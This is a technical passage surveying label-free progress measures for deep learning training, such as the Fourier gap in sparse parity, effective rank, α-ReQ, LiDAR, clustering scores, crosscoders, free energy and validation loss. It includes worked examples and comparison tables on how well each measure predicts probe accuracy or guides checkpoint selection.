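*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) derives a progress measure from the structure of the task rather than from a finished network. The input is a string of $n$ values, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network must find these $k$ positions. Accuracy doesn't show partial progress, because the product over any wrong set of positions has zero correlation with the label, even if only one position is wrong. Accuracy therefore stays near 50% for a long time, then rises suddenly.

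The gradient does contain some information about which inputs are relevant. For example, suppose $n=5$ and $k=2$, and a single neuron starts with all its weights at 1 and outputs the sum of its inputs when that is positive and 0 otherwise. With a loss that rewards correlation with the label, the average gradient is −3/16 for the two relevant weights and +1/16 for the three irrelevant ones. The first step of training therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the others, even though this neuron can't compute the parity.

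Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between the two kinds of gradient a Fourier gap. It suggested a simple measure of progress, the largest change in any weight since the start:

$$\rho_t = \max_i \lvert w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}\rvert .$$

This measure grew gradually during the plateau and distinguished learning from training on noise. They also proved that, for an idealised network with $k \ge 3$, nearly all the training time passes before the error drops below 49%.

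None of a million short runs succeeded, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that training searches at random until it finds the right positions. A random search would succeed most often at the very start. Computing $\rho_t$ doesn't require knowing the relevant positions, but interpreting it as progress requires the theory of this task, because weights in other networks can move a long way without any useful learning.

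### Attempts at more general versions

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition and studies networks that learn other group operations, such as combining permutations. This adds more tasks, but only ones whose mathematics is already well understood.

Some measures can be used without knowing the algorithm a network learns. Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of squared weights, which fell smoothly while the algorithm formed. This was informative there because weight decay was driving the change, but a network can shrink its weights without learning anything. Chou and colleagues' critical dimension, which needs only class labels, is probably the closest to a general progress measure so far, although it doesn't show how the network solves the task. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still named grokking as the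 setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

### Effective rank, eigenvalue decay and LiDAR

If there are no labels at all, researchers can measure the shape of the activations. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed effective rank, a smooth count of the directions that the activations fill. Put the activation vectors of many examples in the rows of a matrix $Z$, compute its singular values $\sigma_k$, and turn them into shares:

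$$\mathrm{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

For the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is 1.75 bits, so the effective rank is $2^{1.75} \approx 3.4$. With four singular values, the effective rank ranges from 1, when only one is non-zero, to 4, when all are equal.

α-ReQ, which Agrawal and colleagues proposed in 2022, describes how fast the spectrum falls. It fits a power law to the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, in decreasing order:

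$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

A small $\alpha$ means the variance is spread over many directions. The recommended value is about 1, partly because of a theoretical result for linear networks with infinitely many dimensions. If the activations in the example have mean zero, their eigenvalues are proportional to 16, 4, 1 and 1. Fitting a line to the logarithms of all four gives $\alpha \approx 2.2$, while fitting only the first three gives 2.5. The choice of fitting range also affects estimates of $\alpha$ for real spectra.

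*LiDAR* (2023) modifies effective rank so that variation between altered views of the same picture counts for less. Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance of the average activations of different pictures and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance among views of one picture. LiDAR takes the eigenvalues of

$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2},$$

turns them into shares and applies the same entropy formula. Suppose that the averages have a variance of 4 in each of two directions, while views of one picture have a variance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. The eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and LiDAR is about 1.65. The averages alone fill two directions equally, but half as much of the variation in the second direction, or less, can be relied on to tell pictures apart.

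All three measures can reveal collapse, in which activations come to fill only a few directions, and none of them requires choosing a property to probe for. But they measure the spread of the activations, which doesn't depend on what each direction encodes, so random noise added in every direction can raise the effective rank.

### How well spectra predict probe accuracy

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 networks with five self-supervised methods. Within each method, a higher effective rank usually went with higher probe accuracy on ImageNet and other datasets. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient, and advise using it only to compare runs of one method. They deliberately varied settings that directly affect the rank, such as the temperature in the loss, so the relation may be weaker among networks that differ in other ways.

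The relation was weaker in a more varied collection of networks. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, compared 260 vision networks on six datasets. The rank correlation between effective rank and linear-probe accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46, and α-ReQ's correlation with accuracy was not significant on most datasets. The researchers measured rank at the encoder's output, whereas Garrido and colleagues had measured it after extra layers that are used only during training and are usually missing from public models.

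The correlation between effective rank and probe accuracy may come partly from network size. On satellite images, the correlation was 0.42, but dividing effective rank by the number of activations changed it to −0.55.

Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable measure in the comparison. It uses each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours to estimate how many numbers are needed to describe the activations locally. Lower values went with higher accuracy, with correlations from −0.76 for flower species to −0.18 for scenes. Its reliability varied with the architecture and the training method.

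These comparisons are between separate networks, but Kakati's encoders also allow a test within single runs, because the factors are known to have become harder to read partway through some of them. Of the eleven label-free signals Kakati tracked, eight had better values in the runs that declined than in comparable runs that didn't. Choosing a checkpoint by training loss, effective rank or LiDAR gave a median $R^2$ 0.21 below the best available, no better than keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by α-ReQ favored early checkpoints, which helped in the runs that declined and hurt in the others.

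One version of LiDAR detected most of the declines, but it was the result of a mistake. Kakati had grouped images with the same energy but different shapes, whereas standard LiDAR groups images made in the same way as the training views. Grouping images by energy requires knowing the factors that generated them. LiDAR also rose during the decline, so someone using it as a quality score would have read the loss of information as an improvement.

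### Clustering agreement and entropy

Another idea is that similar pictures should gather into clearer clusters as a network learns. Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg (2024), in *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress*, tested this every 20 epochs while training small networks with three self-supervised methods. They reduced each activation vector to three dimensions, clustered the results, and computed three measures:

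- **Clustering agreement** compares two clusterings of the same pictures, the second with twice as many clusters, and corrects for agreement by chance.
- **The silhouette score** compares each picture's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.
- **Entropy** measures how evenly the reduced activations fill the space.

These are the correlations with linear-probe accuracy over each run, leaving out the untrained network:

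| Measure | Dataset | SimSiam | SimCLR | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering agreement | CIFAR-10 | −0.21 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| | CIFAR-100 | −0.71 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Silhouette score | CIFAR-10 | −0.59 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| | CIFAR-100 | −0.57 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Entropy | CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | −0.83 | −0.62 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | −0.20 | 0.47 |

Clustering agreement works well for SimCLR, but its correlation has the wrong sign for SimSiam on CIFAR-100. Entropy correlates strongly in both SimSiam runs, but with the opposite sign from SimCLR's on CIFAR-10. A developer would need to calibrate each measure against labels for the same method before knowing whether a rise indicates improvement, although the measures were meant to avoid the need for labels.

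A single checkpoint can also reverse the sign of a correlation. Including the untrained network changes the silhouette score's correlation for SimSiam on CIFAR-100 from −0.57 to 0.16.

The clusters did improve. Their match with the true classes correlated with probe accuracy at 0.91 or higher in all six runs, but computing that match requires the labels. The other measures also used some label information, because Xu and colleagues set the number of clusters to the number of classes. Dai and colleagues' DSE also uses clustering, and its reliability varied by method too.

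### Following features with crosscoders

A probe can find only the property it was trained for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from a small number of them. Separate dictionaries for two checkpoints are hard to compare, because each numbers its features differently and even a new random seed leads to partly different features. A crosscoder fits one dictionary to all checkpoints together. It approximates the vector of item $v$ at checkpoint $t$ by

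$$\hat x_v^{(t)} = b^{(t)} + \sum_f a_{v,f}^{(t)}\, D_f^{(t)}.$$

Feature $f$ keeps the same index at every checkpoint, but its direction vector $D_f^{(t)}$ can rotate and change length. Its strength $a_{v,f}^{(t)}$ is the same at every checkpoint where the feature is active for item $v$, and zero at the others. Researchers can plot the length of $D_f^{(t)}$ to see when a feature appears or fades.

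Crosscoders for activations need a lot of text. Two earlier studies used 400 million and 800 million tokens. *Learning to Read Out* avoids this by training on the readout weights instead, with each vocabulary token's row of weights as one example. In three sizes of Pythia, these weights reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, about 1% of the way through training. Of 21 dictionaries with different settings, 20 gave the same window. A similar early peak in OLMo 2 7B could have been due to chance ($p = 0.12$).

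The description of individual features is much less stable. In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. The share fell to 0.02% when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256 and fitted a new dictionary. A series that starts at step 256 can't show a feature peaking at step 64 and then decaying. So when a public series starts late, a lack of early features is little evidence that the model never had them. The shares also changed with the size of the dictionary and the number of features it could use at once.

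Intervening on features can show whether they affect the model's output. In a reconstruction of the final readout, eight features accounted for most of the preference for the correct verb form. Removing them lowered accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487, while accuracy was 0.931 after removing similar random features.

*Learning to Read Out* also uses a simpler test that needs no dictionary, applying one checkpoint's readout to the final activations of another. For Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, the readout from step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss on activations from step 256 by 1.50 nats, so the earlier activations already contained information that the step-256 readout made poor use of. Swaps are less dependable with a much later readout. The final readout raised accuracy on verb forms at step 1,000 from 0.800 to 0.925, but it scored only 0.566 after the researchers rotated it to match the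 step-1,000 readout, so the gain depended on how the two sets of coordinates were aligned.

### Free energy as a selection criterion

To choose a network for fine-tuning, it may help to know how many good solutions lie near its weights. Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, measure this with free energy. In the simplest case, for a neighbourhood $B$ of the checkpoint's weights and $n$ training examples,

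$$F = -\log \int_B e^{-nL(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL(w^*) + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss, $\varphi$ weights the possible settings, and $w^*$ is the best setting in the neighbourhood. The free energy is low if many nearby settings also have a low loss. The number $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity, and between two checkpoints with equal loss the criterion prefers the one with the lower $\lambda$.

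If the losses differ, the choice depends on how much fine-tuning data there will be. Suppose that checkpoint A has a loss 0.01 lower than B's, but its $\lambda$ is higher by 2. The criterion prefers B when the number of fine-tuning examples $m$ satisfies

$$\frac{m}{\log m} < \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{2}{0.01},$$

where $M$ is the largest factor by which any example is more likely in the new task than in pretraining. With $M=4$, B is preferable up to about 280 examples and A beyond that. A single probe score can't express such a dependence. If the new task includes examples that never occur in pretraining, $M$ is infinite and the theory gives no guidance.

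Munn and Wei trained ResNet-18 models on 64 classes of small photographs, using many different settings, then fine-tuned them on 20 other classes. Free energy correlated with fine-tuned accuracy at −0.82, and at −0.89 with only five examples for each of five classes. For a measure of neural collapse, the contraction of each class towards its average, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.19. The training losses had become too similar to be useful.

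This is good evidence for comparing converged runs with different settings, but weaker evidence for choosing a checkpoint within one run. The theory treats checkpoints as local minima of the loss, and most intermediate ones aren't. The experiments also changed the encoder only slowly during fine-tuning. Estimating free energy requires sampling many weight settings around each checkpoint, which Munn and Wei call a challenge for models with tens of billions of parameters.

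### Validation loss

Validation loss, the loss on held-out examples, is usually available already. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared it with task quality on four commercial datasets. With the model, dataset and recipe fixed, the rank correlation was between −0.38 and −0.88, so a lower loss generally meant better results. The relation did not carry over from one model family to another. Among models with the same loss, a measure of how flat the loss is around the final weights did not reliably help predict task quality. Munn and Wei used a different measure and studied image networks, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it is a reason to test free energy on language models before relying on it.

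Within one fine-tuning run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can be a poor choice. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared three ways of choosing with simply keeping the last checkpoint. One chose the lowest loss, and another chose the most correct generated answers. The third needs no labels: it finds the most common answer among the checkpoints for each question and keeps the checkpoint that agrees with it most often. The table gives the difference from the last checkpoint in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

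| Rule | Mathematics (60 runs) | Common sense (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most correct answers | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Most agreement | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |

Choosing a checkpoint by loss did worse than keeping the last one. The other two rules did better than loss, but neither clearly beat the last checkpoint. In a larger set of these runs, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points, so a better choice could have helped, but about 300 validation questions were too few to make that choice reliably.

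Early in pretraining, validation loss can also reflect how fast the readout learns. *Learning to Read Out* describes small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. After 270 million tokens, the model with four times the normal readout learning rate had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the baseline. When training ended at 10 billion tokens, all the models were within 0.06 nats of each other.

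### Choosing a measure

The table lists the measure that seems adequate for each question with the least work. If a probe is already available, computing its margins takes almost no extra work. Critical noise and neuron profiles are worth the effort mainly when the margins are inconclusive.

| Question about training | Cheapest adequate measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are the activations collapsing into a few directions? | Effective rank, compared only within one method | Unlabelled examples |
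| Has the network lost a particular property? | A refit linear probe at a few checkpoints | Labels for that property |
| Are the classes still separating after probe accuracy has flattened? | The probe's margins, divided by the spread within each class | The probe already fitted |
| Is a known algorithm forming before performance jumps? | Restricted and excluded loss | The algorithm, worked out from a finished network |
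| Is the readout holding back an early checkpoint? | A readout from a slightly later checkpoint, applied to the same activations | Two checkpoints and some text |
| Which features appear that nobody thought to probe for? | A crosscoder on the readout weights, then one on activations if needed | Closely spaced checkpoints from the very start |
| Which settings work best within one fine-tuning recipe? | Validation loss | Held-out examples |
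| Which checkpoint of a fine-tuning run should a developer keep? | The last one, unless task scores on separate questions favour another | Nothing, or a large validation set |
| Which of several small pretrained networks will adapt best to an unknown task? | Free energy | The pretraining data and repeated sampling around each network |
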